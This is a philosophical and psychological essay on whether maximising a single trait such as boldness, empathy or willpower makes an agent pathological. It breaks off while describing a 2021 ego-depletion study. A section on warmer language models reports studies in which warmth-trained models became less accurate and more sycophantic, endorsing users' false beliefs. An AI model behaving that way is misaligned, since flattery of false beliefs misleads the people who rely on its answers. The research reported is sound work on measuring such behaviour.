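# Whether maximising any single human trait produces a pathological agent

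## The question, its terms and the classical answers

Many people think that any good human trait turns bad if it goes far enough. Unlimited generosity ends in ruin, and a person of unlimited patience would put up with anything. The idea is very old (the temple at Delphi bore the words "nothing in excess"). Its strong form holds that maximising any single trait that people admire produces a pathological agent. The question belongs partly to ethics, since any answer needs a standard of good and bad character, and partly to moral psychology, since the answer depends on how traits work together in a person.

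In that form the claim is too loose to test, because most of its words can mean more than one thing. A trait is a lasting disposition to feel, think or act in a certain way, and a person can have more or less of it. Boldness, for example, is the disposition to feel little fear and to go towards danger. Suppose Anna steers a lifeboat on a rough coast. At the lowest level of boldness, she finds a reason to stay ashore whenever the wind rises, and people she could have reached drown. With a little more, she goes out if the rest of the crew will. With more still, she launches on nights when the others hesitate, and she is right to, because there is a man on the rocks and the boat can handle the sea. At the next level, she launches into a sea that will probably sink the boat, to fetch an empty dinghy. At the maximum, she seeks out every danger and launches in a hurricane even when nobody is missing.

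Something went wrong between the man on the rocks and the dinghy, and the difference in Anna was how bold she was. This is a fairly good intuitive case for the claim. The story should not be described as courage carried too far, because boldness and courage are different sorts of thing. Boldness is a raw trait: one can say how much Anna has without saying whether the amount is right. Courage is a virtue, a disposition to respond rightly, so the right amount is part of its definition. The launch for the dinghy is certainly very bold, but it is doubtful whether it is courageous at all.

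In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (fourth century BC), Aristotle drew much the same distinction between natural virtue and virtue in the strict sense. He thought children and wild animals can be brave by nature, but that such qualities do harm without reason, just as a strong body without sight stumbles badly. Natural virtue becomes virtue in the strict sense through prudence, a common translation of his word for practical wisdom, which is the ability to judge what matters in a situation and how much of each response it calls for.

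"Pathological" also has more than one meaning. An agent may be bad for herself, bad for others, or unable to function as an agent, meaning that she cannot form aims and carry them through. Anna at the limit is plausibly all three, because she drowns, her crew drown with her, and she never finishes a rescue before leaving for a worse danger on the horizon. But an agent can easily be pathological in one sense and not in another. A reckless skipper with good luck can live happily to ninety after getting several of his crew killed. A ruthless person may function very well as an agent and do more harm to others as a result.

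"Maximising" a trait can mean raising it alone, leaving every other trait as it is, or raising it at the others' expense, by drawing on time, attention or care that they need. If Anna's boldness rises alone, she keeps her eye for weather, her affection for the crew and her wish to get home. It is then puzzling that she launches for the dinghy, because she can see that the boat will sink, and she minds. If boldness were only the absence of fear, she would presumably stay ashore. She launches only if boldness includes a pull towards danger strong enough to outweigh everything else she cares about. If her boldness instead rises at the others' expense, she spends her evenings looking for storms rather than studying charts, stops listening to nervous crewmen, and after a few years is a worse sailor. Much of the damage then comes from lost seamanship, and the lesson may be only that people have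 limited hours and attention.

Two ways of maximising and three senses of "pathological" give six possible claims about boldness alone. A general claim could also cover every trait or only most, and could treat the bad result as certain or merely likely. One healthy counterexample refutes the claim about every trait but barely weakens the claim about most.

### What a trait needs beside it

Two of the best-known classical answers have little to do with how much of a trait a person has. In Plato's *Meno* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates and the young nobleman Meno try to work out what virtue is. Socrates observes that people call health, strength, beauty and wealth profitable, yet these sometimes do harm, depending on whether people use them rightly. He then asks whether the same is true of the goods of the soul, among them temperance, justice, courage, memory and quickness to learn.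 He finds that it is true of those that are not themselves a kind of knowledge. Courage without prudence, for example, is only a sort of boldness, which harms a man who lacks sense and profits a man who has it. Socrates generalises this to everything that the soul undertakes or endures. Its qualities are in themselves neither profitable nor harmful, but become one or the other when wisdom or folly is added. Since he and Meno have agreed that virtue is always profitable, Socrates concludes that it must be a sort of wisdom.

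On this view Anna's trouble began before the dinghy. Without sense, even her second step was dangerous, since the rest of the crew may lack sense too. With enough wisdom, any amount of boldness is safe, because she would use it only where it helped. So an altered form of the claim is true of every trait except wisdom. Each of these traits can do harm at any level, and if a high level matters, it is presumably because a strong trait without guidance does more damage than a weak one.

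Wisdom is an exception largely by definition, though. It means here knowing the right use of everything else, so a wisdom that led people astray would not count as wisdom. It is also unclear how much wisdom could do by itself. If Anna had perfect judgement and no boldness, she would know that she ought to launch but would stay on the quay. The Greek name for acting against one's own best judgement is akrasia. Socrates famously doubted that it happens, which may be why the gap between knowing and acting does not trouble him. Aristotle thought Socrates was right that the virtues imply prudence but wrong that they are all forms of it.

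Immanuel Kant made a similar argument with a different exception. *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (the *Groundwork* of 1785, in Thomas Kingsmill Abbott's translation) begins with the claim that only a good will is good without qualification. A good will is, roughly, one that does its duty because it is duty. Kant's list of things that fall short overlaps with the list in *Meno*: intelligence, wit, judgement, courage, resolution and perseverance, then power, riches, honour and health. These are desirable in many respects, but they can become extremely bad when the will that uses them is not good. The list even includes moderation in the passions, self-control and calm deliberation, which Kant complained that the ancients had praised unconditionally. He wrote that a villain's coolness makes him far more dangerous and also directly more abominable in our eyes.

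If Anna used her boat to strip stranded ships before their owners could reach them, any increase in her boldness, seamanship or calm, even from a low level, would tend to make her worse for others. No middle amount would be safe. The usual advice to keep every trait moderate would not help, because moderation is one of the traits that make her good at stripping ships.

Plato and Kant seem to disagree about wisdom, because Kant put judgement among the gifts that a villain can have. Another of Aristotle's distinctions in Book 6, between prudence (practical wisdom) and cleverness (the ability to find means to an end), removes much of the disagreement. A villain can be clever, but Aristotle held that prudence is impossible without moral virtue, and that whoever has prudence has all the other virtues as well. If he was right, nobody can maximise prudence alone.

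Kant's exception is narrower than it looks. A good will that achieved nothing, through bad luck or want of power, would on his view still shine like a jewel by its own light. That is a statement about worth. It is compatible with a person of perfectly good will misreading the sea and drowning her crew, which would make her bad for others in the plainest sense. (Nor does it settle whether a moral saint, someone as morally good as a person can be, would have a life worth wanting.)

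### How much is right

Amounts matter much more in Aristotle's account. In *Book 2* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he defined moral virtue as a state of character concerned with choice, lying in a mean relative to us, where reason fixes the mean as a prudent person would. The mean is relative to us because the right amount differs between people. If ten pounds of food a day is too much for someone and two pounds too little, a trainer does not automatically prescribe six, the arithmetical mean, because six might be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. People can also feel fear, confidence, anger and pity too much or too little, but feeling them well also means feeling them at the right times, about the right objects, towards the right people, from the right motive and in the right way.

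So the doctrine is not advice to be moderate. If Anna were always moderately bold, she would still leave the man on the rocks in a bad gale and still turn out for the occasional dinghy.

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the man who fears nothing and goes to meet every danger becomes rash, and in Book 3 he described someone who feared nothing, "neither earthquakes nor the waves", as a sort of madman or insensitive person. Yet he also denied that anyone can have too much courage or temperance. The two statements are consistent because they concern different scales. Let *b* be the amount of boldness that Anna shows on a given night, and *g*(*b*) how good a response that is. As *b* rises from zero, *g* rises to a peak and then falls, and the claim about boldness is that it falls a long way. Courage is the disposition to be at the peak, wherever it lies that night, rather than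 a value of *b*, and nobody can be too close to the peak. Aristotle could therefore call virtue a mean in its definition and an extreme in respect of what is best. The claim that maximising a trait produces a pathological agent then holds, at most, for traits whose description doesn't already specify the right amount.

Readers have doubted that Aristotle's own examples fit his account of virtue as a mean between two vices. Young, in *The Doctrine of the Mean*, points out that courage seems to have too many vices: cowardice, rashness, an excess of fearlessness and arguably a fourth. This suggests that Anna's boldness was never a single trait. Too little fear and too much confidence are different faults, and Aristotle remarked that most overconfident people are partly cowards, who wish for danger beforehand but shrink back when it comes. Justice, on Young's reading, is a blatant exception,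 since Aristotle opposed only one vice to it, injustice.

A more general objection appears in *An Ingenuous Account of the Doctrine of the Mean*, which reports a critic's point that many vices, including intemperance, typically consist in having feelings about the wrong objects. Anna might launch exactly as often as she should, but if she always launched for the yachts and never for the fishing boats, her disposition would still be bad. This limits the claim without refuting it. Someone with maximal boldness is bold about everything at all times, including the wrong things, but being bold about the wrong things does not require maximal boldness, and much bad character involves no maximised trait at all.

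Aristotle's answer is also hard to apply, because it defines the right amount of boldness only as the amount a prudent person would choose. In his second *Enquiry* (*An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, 1751), David Hume took it as common ground that no quality is absolutely blameable or praiseworthy and that everything depends on degree, and he added that utility chiefly determines the right degree. His example is speed in business, where people who have too little never finish anything and those who have too much rush into badly planned ventures. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) gives his general test as whether a character tends to be useful or agreeable to its possessor or to others.

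By that test, the right degree of a trait depends on the job. Hume thought discretion the quality most necessary to any useful enterprise. Without it, he said, great abilities can be fatal to their owner, just as Polyphemus's size and strength only left him more exposed once he was blinded. Yet he thought discretion might have been a fault in Cromwell, because it did not suit such vast plans. Fabius was a cautious general and Scipio an enterprising one; both succeeded, but each would have failed in the other's situation. For Hume, the best character would use enterprise or caution as the purpose required, though he suspected that this was too perfect for human nature. His nearest example was Marshal Turenne, who took more risks in the field as he grew older, because by then he knew every incident of war. Turenne's knowledge grew along with his boldness, so his case does not show what happens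 when boldness alone increases.

Hume comes closest of these four philosophers to accepting the claim for all traits, but he also noticed a complication, which is that people go on admiring qualities they recognise as excessive. They say that a man is "too good" when his attention to others goes beyond the proper bounds, or that he is too intrepid. Hume thought such reproaches imply more esteem than many tributes do. In the earlier *Treatise* he wrote that even the weaknesses of benevolence are amiable, and that people would esteem someone whose grief for a friend was excessive. Charles XII of Sweden ruined his own country by his bravery and inflexibility, and harmed his neighbours too. Hume said that spectators still admire him, and might even approve of his conduct if it did not sometimes look too much like madness. Harm and blame are separate here, so a critic who calls Charles pathological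 has to say which one they mean.

The other complication is cheerfulness. Hume conceded in a footnote that people could scarcely blame anyone for an excess of it, except that dissolute mirth without a proper cause is a sure sign of folly. The fault in that case is the lack of a cause, and the amount of cheer seems innocent. If so, his rule about degree has at least one doubtful instance.

### When the claim is true by definition

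The claim that too much boldness is bad is true by definition, because "too much" already means an amount that is bad. It would be equally true of patience or any other trait, so we learn nothing about boldness from it. Many trait words have a similar judgement built in. Hume remarked that no one ever esteemed rashness or obstinacy, which is true but uninformative, since rashness means boldness in a bad amount. Aristotle wrote that the names of spite, envy and shamelessness already imply badness, as do those of theft and murder, and that it makes no sense to look for the right quantity of them, because they are bad in any amount.

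The opposing view can also be made true by definition. If courage means having the right amount of boldness, then "nobody can be too courageous" is true but gives no information about people. With these definitions, each side can dismiss any counterexample. A defender of the claim can say that a fearless woman who flourishes was not bold to excess, and his opponent can say that a brave man who got his crew killed did not show real courage.

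One has to work in the right order to get a real question. The first step is to describe the trait without praise or blame. For Anna, this might be the height of wave at which she still launches, and how often she launches when nobody is in danger. The second is to define "pathological" and choose a way to recognise it, such as deaths aboard or rescues that she abandons halfway. The last is to raise the trait and observe what happens. Deaths might climb steadily, level off, or climb only in boats where seamanship had also declined, which would shift suspicion from boldness to the traits it had crowded out. Psychologists who compare questionnaire scores for conscientiousness with how people later fare work in roughly this order, so their findings at the high end can either support the claim or count against it.

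Put this way, Aristotle's curve becomes a prediction that includes where the downturn comes. For boldness, it seems to come well within the range of actual people, as with Charles XII. For another trait, *g* might turn down only at a level no human has ever reached. The claim would then be true of that trait's maximum even though nobody had ever met an example.

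## Empathy without limit

Psychologists use "empathy" for at least two capacities. Affective empathy is feeling what one believes another person feels, and cognitive empathy is understanding what someone feels without necessarily feeling it. Compassion is concern for another person's good and a wish to help, without sharing the person's feeling. Affective empathy is the natural one to test because many people would like to see more of it and because, like boldness, it is a raw trait.

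The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen placed people on a scale of empathy from Level 0, where they have none, to Level 6, where they are always thinking about other people's feelings. His example of Level 6 is Hannah, a psychotherapist who reads a visitor's face and posture at the door, hears sadness in a short reply and at once asks what has happened. She does this with clients, friends and people she has only just met. Baron-Cohen admires her, but the psychologist Paul Bloom retold her case in a 2014 essay for Boston Review and asked what it must be like to be her. Hannah attends to people because she can't stop, not because she particularly respects them or has adopted a principle of kindness. Bloom reckoned that a selfish person might live ninety-nine parts for himself and one for everyone else, and that Hannah does the reverse.

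Bloom also doubted that she would make a good friend. Friends tease each other, gossip and share projects, and few people want a friend who treats them as a patient. An elderly relative of his with cancer valued doctors who listened and understood, but benefited most from those who stayed calm when he was anxious.

Bloom based his account of the harm to Hannah herself on research by Vicki Helgeson and Heidi Fritz into "unmitigated communion", their name for an excessive concern with others that puts others' needs before one's own. Their questionnaire has nine items, such as "I can't say no when someone asks me for help". People with high scores report giving support and getting little back in their relationships, and they are more prone to depression and anxiety. Women usually score higher than men, and the results suggest that this partly explains why women suffer depression about twice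 as often as men.

This is weaker evidence about affective empathy than it looks. The condition is excessive by definition, so we should expect it to be bad for people. The items Bloom quotes are about worrying and being unable to refuse, but someone could feel other people's pain very strongly and still say no. Bloom is also only guessing that Hannah would score high. The link with depression could run the other way, since depressed people may find it harder to refuse. The research does support the narrower claim that caring for others tends to go badly for carers who neglect their own needs.

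### Training in empathy and training in compassion

Experiments that increase empathy avoid some of these problems. The neuroscientist Tania Singer scanned the brain of Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk and former scientist, while he meditated. When he directed compassion towards people who were suffering, the brain regions that normally respond to others' pain did not become active, and he reported a warm, positive state. When he tried to share the suffering instead, those regions became active, and he said the experience soon became intolerable and felt much like burnout.

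Ricard is a single subject and an expert, but Klimecki, Singer and colleagues (2014) tested the same contrast on a group of volunteers, in an experiment Peterson (2017) describes in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?* The volunteers lay in a scanner and watched films, some of everyday scenes and some of people suffering, and rated their feelings after each one. They did this after training in empathy, which encouraged them to resonate with the suffering, and again after training in compassion, which encouraged calm goodwill. Empathy training increased both their empathic reactions and their negative feelings. Compassion training increased their positive feelings, and the scans showed a different pattern of activity. Boston Review reported that, in Singer's results, people who had trained in empathy felt worse even about the everyday scenes.

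This is fairly good evidence that more affective empathy makes a person feel worse, because the bad feelings followed the training. But compassion training always came second, so it may have worked partly as a relief from the first course. Peterson adds that the films never showed anyone happy. Someone who shared delight as readily as pain might feel better overall, and an experiment with only everyday scenes and suffering could not show this. The volunteers also only watched, so the experiment does not show which training would have made them more helpful. Bloom reported that compassion training also increased altruism in Singer's work, but that claim needs evidence other than the films.

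### One child on a waiting list

Hannah's empathy causes problems mostly for her, but Bloom's better-known criticism is that affective empathy makes people unfair. They feel it more readily for people who are attractive, or who share their looks or nationality. They also feel it for particular individuals, so it doesn't help them see that a hundred deaths are worse than one. This matters for policies such as vaccination, which burden identifiable people for the sake of future benefits to people who can't be identified.

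In an experiment that Bloom cites, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov (2005) gave people the chance to pay towards medicine for one sick child or for a group of eight. Participants who had identifying details, such as names and pictures, were willing to give more to the one child than to the eight. Peterson doubts that empathy explains this. Ratings of distress accounted for the difference, while ratings of sympathy and compassion did not, and he regards distress as a feeling about oneself. But distress is roughly what one would expect from someone who shares another's pain, so the result may support Bloom. Peterson is more convincing when he questions whether the choice was wrong, since giving $10 to each of eight children does not obviously do more good than giving $80 to one.

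In the second of two experiments in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995), American undergraduates heard an interview with a terminally ill child, not knowing that she was fictitious. The child was waiting for a drug that would improve her quality of life but not cure her. Participants could move her up the waiting list, knowing that this would displace children who had waited longer or were more seriously ill. The researchers asked some participants to imagine how the child felt, and told others to be objective or gave them no instruction. Of those asked to imagine her feelings, 73% moved her up, compared with a minority of the others.

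A short instruction therefore led most people to make a choice that looks plainly unjust, but it is less clear which feeling was responsible. Participants rated how sympathetic, warm, compassionate and tender they felt, not how far they shared the child's pain. Batson similarly defined empathic concern in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), for the National Humanities Center, as emotion felt for someone in need, such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. Bloom would replace empathy with feelings close to these, so the experiment counts against compassion for one person at least as much as against sharing her pain.

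The instruction also concerned only one child, and participants were not asked to imagine the sicker children further up the list. The result could mean that they had too much empathy for the girl or too little for everyone else.

### Correcting empathy or doing without it

In *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) accept nearly all of Bloom's complaints about empathy's bias and insensitivity to numbers, but disagree with his remedy. They argue that understanding someone's pain is not enough to make people help, since con men and torturers understand it too. Something else has to make people care. Bloom suggests compassion and concern, but Persson and Savulescu point out that these have the same faults. People feel more compassion for those who are near, familiar and identifiable than for anonymous crowds. This may be because compassion gets its force from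 empathy. If so, people who got rid of empathy might stop caring about anyone, including their future selves.

Persson and Savulescu's alternative depends on a different account of empathy. On their account, someone who empathises with a man who has hit his thumb imagines being him and feeling the pain, rather than feeling pain in her own thumb. This imagining can be automatic, but it can also be deliberate, so reasoning can direct it. A smoker automatically imagines a pain that threatens him this afternoon, but hardly imagines lung cancer in thirty years. If he reasons that the later pain will be just as real when it comes, and deliberately pictures it for long enough, he can become more willing to stop smoking. The same method works for empathy with other people. If someone notices that she has little feeling for a man because he is dirty or deformed, she can recognise that his suffering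 matters no less and make an effort to imagine it. For a large group, she can imagine one arbitrary member and tell herself that each of the others is equally real. They expect this to reduce the biases of empathy without ever quite removing them.

The main disagreement is whether anyone can care about others without having empathised with them first. Bloom thinks a person can value the lives of starving children in the abstract and give money without imagining starvation. Persson and Savulescu agree that people often help without empathising at that moment, for example when they grab a pedestrian about to step in front of a bus, but they suggest that earlier empathy formed this habit. Ricard's scans are compatible with either view, since his calm compassion might have grown out of years of empathising with people.

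Better evidence would come from people who had never had much affective empathy. Bloom cites people with autism and Asperger syndrome, who on Baron-Cohen's account are typically low in both kinds of empathy, yet often have strong moral codes and are more likely to suffer cruelty than to inflict it. Peterson replies that they have trouble navigating the social world, sometimes in ways that matter morally. But this bears on whether they know what to do, and hardly on whether they want to do it. The evidence on motivation seems to favour Bloom, although researchers disagree about whether such people lack empathy or simply do not use it.

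Persson and Savulescu agree with Bloom that empathy should not be maximised, writing that it is "emphatically not the case that the more we empathize, the better". Too much empathy can exhaust people, and doctors who became absorbed in imagining their patients' suffering might be unable to treat them. But Persson and Savulescu add that a morally enlightened person can still be in a crushing state of mind, as long as it does not stop her from doing what she should.

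Peterson replies that Bloom treats empathy as a fixed trait, like eye colour, when people can train it. His evidence includes the comparison of the two trainings itself, studies in which medical students' empathy fell during medical school, and one in which training improved doctors' empathy as rated by their patients. He acknowledges that much of this work is at an early stage. If people can learn to empathise better, he sees little reason to be against empathy. He regards it as a virtue that people acquire over time and that moral life as a whole requires, even though many single judgements do not. A child who sees another child hit by a baseball winces, and so learns something about pain without having to work it out.

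That may well be right, but it does not show that the raw trait is safe to maximise. Empathy in Peterson's sense cannot go too far, just as courage in Aristotle's sense cannot. Peterson agrees that affective empathy alone can be too strong, perhaps as in people who can't bear to watch someone else have an injection. Bloom's position is also milder than his slogan. His essay ends by likening empathy to anger. He would want a child of his to be capable of anger, but not too much of it, and to govern it with reason and concern for others.

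Peterson also argues that people who ignore the suffering of outsiders have too little empathy, and that more of it might be the cure. This point matters more to the question of maximising empathy.

A public dispute in 2025 and 2026 began from the opposite complaint, that misplaced empathy, for illegal immigrants and criminals for example, leads societies to adopt policies that harm their own members and may eventually destroy them. Gad Saad, a marketing professor, popularised the phrase "suicidal empathy" for this. Elon Musk brought it to a much larger audience in February 2025, when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that empathy was the fundamental weakness of Western civilisation, though he also said that he believed in empathy if it took in civilisation as a whole. Critics reply that the phrase is used to excuse cruelty, and that the policies rest largely on law and principle, which cannot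 be refuted by showing that their supporters feel too much empathy. Much of the dispute is about how much harm the policies do, and measuring anyone's empathy would not settle that.

### Empathy with everyone

Saad thinks empathy reaches too far, while Bloom thinks it does not reach far enough. If Bloom is right, a person with complete empathy would not have the fault he describes, because she would leave nobody out. This is probably the best reply to Bloom, since it accepts all of his evidence but treats it as evidence about partial empathy.

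Philosophers had described such agents long before. Roderick Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), proposed that to call an act right is to say an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all at once, as vividly as if he were perceiving them. He is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal person. R.M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. Hare argued that if I fully grasp what it is like to be you and to want something, I must now want it to happen to me, just as strongly, if I were in your place. The archangel does this for everyone a decision affects, then weighs the resulting wants as though they were his own.

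Either figure would picture the sicker children on Batson's waiting list as vividly as the girl in the interview, and would presumably leave her place on the list unchanged.

It is less obvious that an agent with unlimited affective empathy could do the same. Let *wᵢ* be how strongly an agent responds to person *i*, and *uᵢ* how well that person fares under a given option. If empathy alone moves her, she chooses the option with the largest sum of *wᵢuᵢ*. Multiplying every *wᵢ* by the same positive number does not change her choice, so her impartiality depends only on whether the weights are equal. But her distress is roughly the sum of *wᵢsᵢ*, where *sᵢ* is how much person *i* is suffering now, so it grows with the size of the weights.

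If every *wᵢ* is 1, she is perfectly impartial and feels all the pain in the world at full strength. If only one person in ten thousand is in agony at a given moment, she feels about 800,000 agonies at once. She feels everyone's joys too, but it is hard to believe that these would leave her fit to plan a vaccination programme. If every *wᵢ* is instead one billionth, she ranks all the options in exactly the same way and hardly notices the pain. Complete empathy at full strength would therefore make an agent both impartial and overwhelmed, but she would be just as impartial if she felt everything far more weakly.

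Firth and Hare avoided the problem by giving their figures other qualities. Firth's observer is dispassionate, so it has none of the emotions that attach to particular people as such. Hare's archangel has no human weaknesses, so it does not burn out, and it takes on other people's preferences rather than their pain. Both figures seem closer to perfect cognitive empathy with equal concern for everyone than to unlimited affective empathy.

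Persson and Savulescu describe a case that shows what empathy without limit might be like. If someone connected your nervous system to another person's, so that you felt his pain in full, you would want it to stop about as much as he did. But they think you could no longer empathise with him, because nobody can imagine a pain they are already having. You could not tell from the pain itself that it was his. An agent with millions of such connections would be in great pain and unable to tell, from the feeling alone, whom to help. She would therefore be unable to function as an agent, which is worse than Hannah's condition.

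Empathy alone would not fully settle the order of the waiting list, even for a calm agent who gave every child equal weight. She would favour the sicker children because they suffer more. But some children had a claim only because they had waited longer, and a long wait need not make anyone suffer more. Their claim rests on fairness, and Persson and Savulescu treat the sense of justice as a motive separate from concern for others.

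People cannot become like Hare's archangel by empathising harder. Persson and Savulescu report Bloom's view that nobody can empathise with more than one or two people at a time. Trying harder would therefore mostly intensify people's feeling for whoever is in front of them, making them more like Hannah than the archangel. Hare thought that ordinary people should mostly follow good general principles, because they lack the archangel's knowledge and easily deceive themselves.

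### Warmer language models

Nobody can increase one trait in a person, hold the others constant and count the resulting mistakes. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) came closer to this with language models, the programs behind chatbots. They took 3,667 chatbot answers from 1,617 real conversations with people and used GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models of different sizes on the warmer answers and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with checkable answers.

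The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models did worse on all four tasks, by 7.43 percentage points on average, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. When users said they were sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to endorse a user's false belief, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

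Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. These results suggest that warmth caused the warm models' extra errors.

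Warmth here means that a model's answers lead users to see good intentions in it, and nothing in the experiment shows that the models felt anything. It may also have raised more than one trait. The rewriting instructions, which appear in the earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), asked for all facts to stay the same, but also for answers that validated the user's feelings. Validating a feeling is not far from agreeing with the belief behind it. (The published title, with its "can reduce", is more cautious than the preprint's.)

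Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They rebuilt the training set at almost ten times the size and added a control that kept the answers in their original tone. Three models trained on the control answers often declined as much as the models trained on warm answers, or more. One of them lost 27 points on a mathematics test after control training and 23 after warm training. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short test questions.

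Their models were all small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and small models may suffer more from any training of this sort. Warmth also accounts for some of the harm in their results. Warm training lowered two of the three models' general knowledge scores more than neutral training did. In a further experiment, where the training data resembled the tests, training on uniformly warm answers lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Models whose training varied the tone with the subject scored higher in every case. In a preliminary run, Shi and colleagues also rewarded one model directly for empathy, which is nearer to maximising the trait. Its empathy rose, while its factual recall and honesty fell.

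An informal replication on the forum LessWrong, *emergent sycophancy*, also had a neutral control. In scripted conversations with an increasingly deluded user, the warm model did worse than the control and the cold model did better. The replication used only nine scripts, and its author had trouble reproducing the original sycophancy test, so it adds only a little support.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible reason why the results differ between models. It treats warmth and compliance as two directions in a model's internal activity, with an angle *θ* between them. A push of length *d* towards warmth also moves the model *d* cos *θ* towards compliance. If cos *θ* is close to 1, warmth cannot be raised alone, but if it is close to 0, warmth can rise with little effect on compliance. The paper found a high cos *θ* in one model before training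 and low values in two others. It also reports that training with a less agreeable persona made models safer and left all of them warmer than before.

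## Willpower that never fails

Hannah listens to everyone because she cannot stop. Many people would say she needs more willpower, or self-control, which is the ability to act on one's goals despite temptation. Anna needs it too, if she knows she ought to launch but stays on the quay. Willpower helps with so many failings that it is hard to see how anyone could have too much of it.

*When Willpower Attacks*, a 2009 LessWrong post by the user jimrandomh, argues that people can have too much willpower. Writers on the forum had discussed only harmful failures of willpower, such as procrastination, overeating and addiction. The post suggests that this sample is skewed, because some failures of willpower do people good.

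The argument starts with the body and its habits, which supply a default response to most situations, such as sleeping for about eight hours or eating what one craves. These defaults carry information that a conscious plan may lack, since a craving can be a response to a missing nutrient. Willpower lets people override a default, but they need more of it the further they depart from the default and the longer they keep this up. Someone who tries to give up sleep needs more willpower each night, until she needs more than she has and falls asleep. Someone on a diet that lacks a vital nutrient finds it harder to follow as the deficiency gets worse, and lapses. Soldiers who have promised to fight to the death break, surrender and live. In each case the plan was bad for the person who made it, and the damage was limited because their willpower failed, which would not happen if willpower were unlimited.

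Some of the post's factual claims are doubtful. It says that rats die when experimenters keep them awake for too long, and that people on stimulants can die the same way. Commenters asked for human cases, but no reply gave a clear one. One commenter noted that the experimenters made the rats walk whenever they dozed off, which may itself have harmed them. Another mentioned Randy Gardner, who went eleven days without sleep and seemed healthy decades later. Several said that modafinil, a drug that suppresses sleepiness, does its users little harm, and that sleepiness kills far more people at the wheel than it saves. But a regular user's account of the drug fits the post better. Without the urge to sleep, he had to watch himself for a pale face, bloodshot eyes or the start of a cough, and he warned that people who forgot to rest would wear themselves down within a couple of weeks.

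The post also claims, without evidence, that only lapses would keep someone on a no-fat diet alive. A commenter asked how many people die of dieting and how many of obesity. Appetite may have suited a world in which food was scarce, in which case cravings still carry information, but about that world rather than the present one.

### When failures of willpower help

One commenter thought the real mistake was assuming that a person with unlimited willpower would use all of it. Willpower is only the ability to do what one thinks best. A person with good judgment will not decide to stay awake for a week if that would harm her. Someone who harms herself this way does so because she decided badly, not because she has too much willpower.

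This is right about capacities in general, since having one does not force anyone to use it. But the reply depends on good judgement, which raising willpower alone does not change. Suppose a share *p* of someone's plans are bad. She gains *B* from carrying out a good plan, loses *H* from carrying out a bad one, and neither gains nor loses from a plan she abandons. If she abandons a share *g* of her good plans and a share *b* of her bad ones, her failures of willpower prevent an average loss of *pbH* and an average gain of (1 − *p*)*gB*. She is better off with these failures than with unfailing willpower if *pbH* is larger.

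Suppose one plan in ten is bad, and she abandons half of the bad plans and a tenth of the good ones. Each good plan she completes gains her *B*. If each bad plan she completes loses her 20*B*, then by abandoning plans she avoids an average loss of 1.0*B* per plan and gives up an average gain of only 0.09*B*. If a bad plan loses her only *B*, she avoids a loss of 0.05*B* and still gives up 0.09*B*, so unfailing willpower would be better for her.

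If willpower fails equally often on good and bad plans, so that *b* equals *g*, failures help only when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. Her plans then do more harm than good overall, and she should stop overriding her defaults altogether. For anyone whose plans are good on balance, failures help only if they affect bad plans more often than good ones. The post's argument requires this pattern, which will hold if bad plans tend to hurt more.

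Another way it could be true appears in *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The essay tells a story, without vouching for it, in which a planning part of the mind competes with older instincts, and the winner depends partly on which has been more successful in the past. The planner would then lose most often where its record was worst. (The essay adds that AI systems might be weak-willed for the same reason, if training gave them reflexes first and planning later.)

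Even if willpower does fail more often on bad plans, a person whose willpower never fails might not need those failures. As long as she still feels hungry or exhausted, she can treat the feeling as evidence against her plan and change it. She would lose only the forced stop that comes when willpower fails, which matters when she misreads or ignores the evidence.

### Does willpower run out?

The post says that every kind of willpower draws on finite resources, such as glucose and focused attention, so that effort in one area leaves less for another. This theory, called ego depletion, was popular in psychology in 2009. It predicts that people who have just used self-control on one task will do worse on the next. *The Bitter Truth About Sugar and Willpower* (Vadillo, Gold and Osman, 2016) traces the glucose explanation to nine studies from 2007, which reported, among other things, that blood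 glucose falls after a self-control task. Vadillo and colleagues checked the pattern of significant results in the experiments on glucose for signs of selective publication, and concluded that publication or reporting bias may have influenced the reported effects.

The wider theory did badly when 23 laboratories tested it together. Hagger and colleagues (2016), in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, combined results from 2,141 people and found an effect of *d* = 0.04, with a margin of error that included zero (*d* is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations). Defenders of the theory blamed the method. According to *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, the psychologist Junhua Dang reanalysed the data and found that the procedure had mostly failed to deplete participants.

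That excuse is less convincing for the next large test. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, asked experts on depletion to propose tasks and ran the experiment in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people. In some laboratories, participants crossed out every letter "e" on a page. On a second page, half of them kept the same rule and half followed a harder one about neighbouring vowels. Everyone then tried to trace three geometric figures without lifting the pen, two of which were impossible, and the researchers measured how long they persisted and how many attempts they made. In the other laboratories, participants wrote about a recent trip, half of them without using any word that contained an "a" or an "n", and then answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

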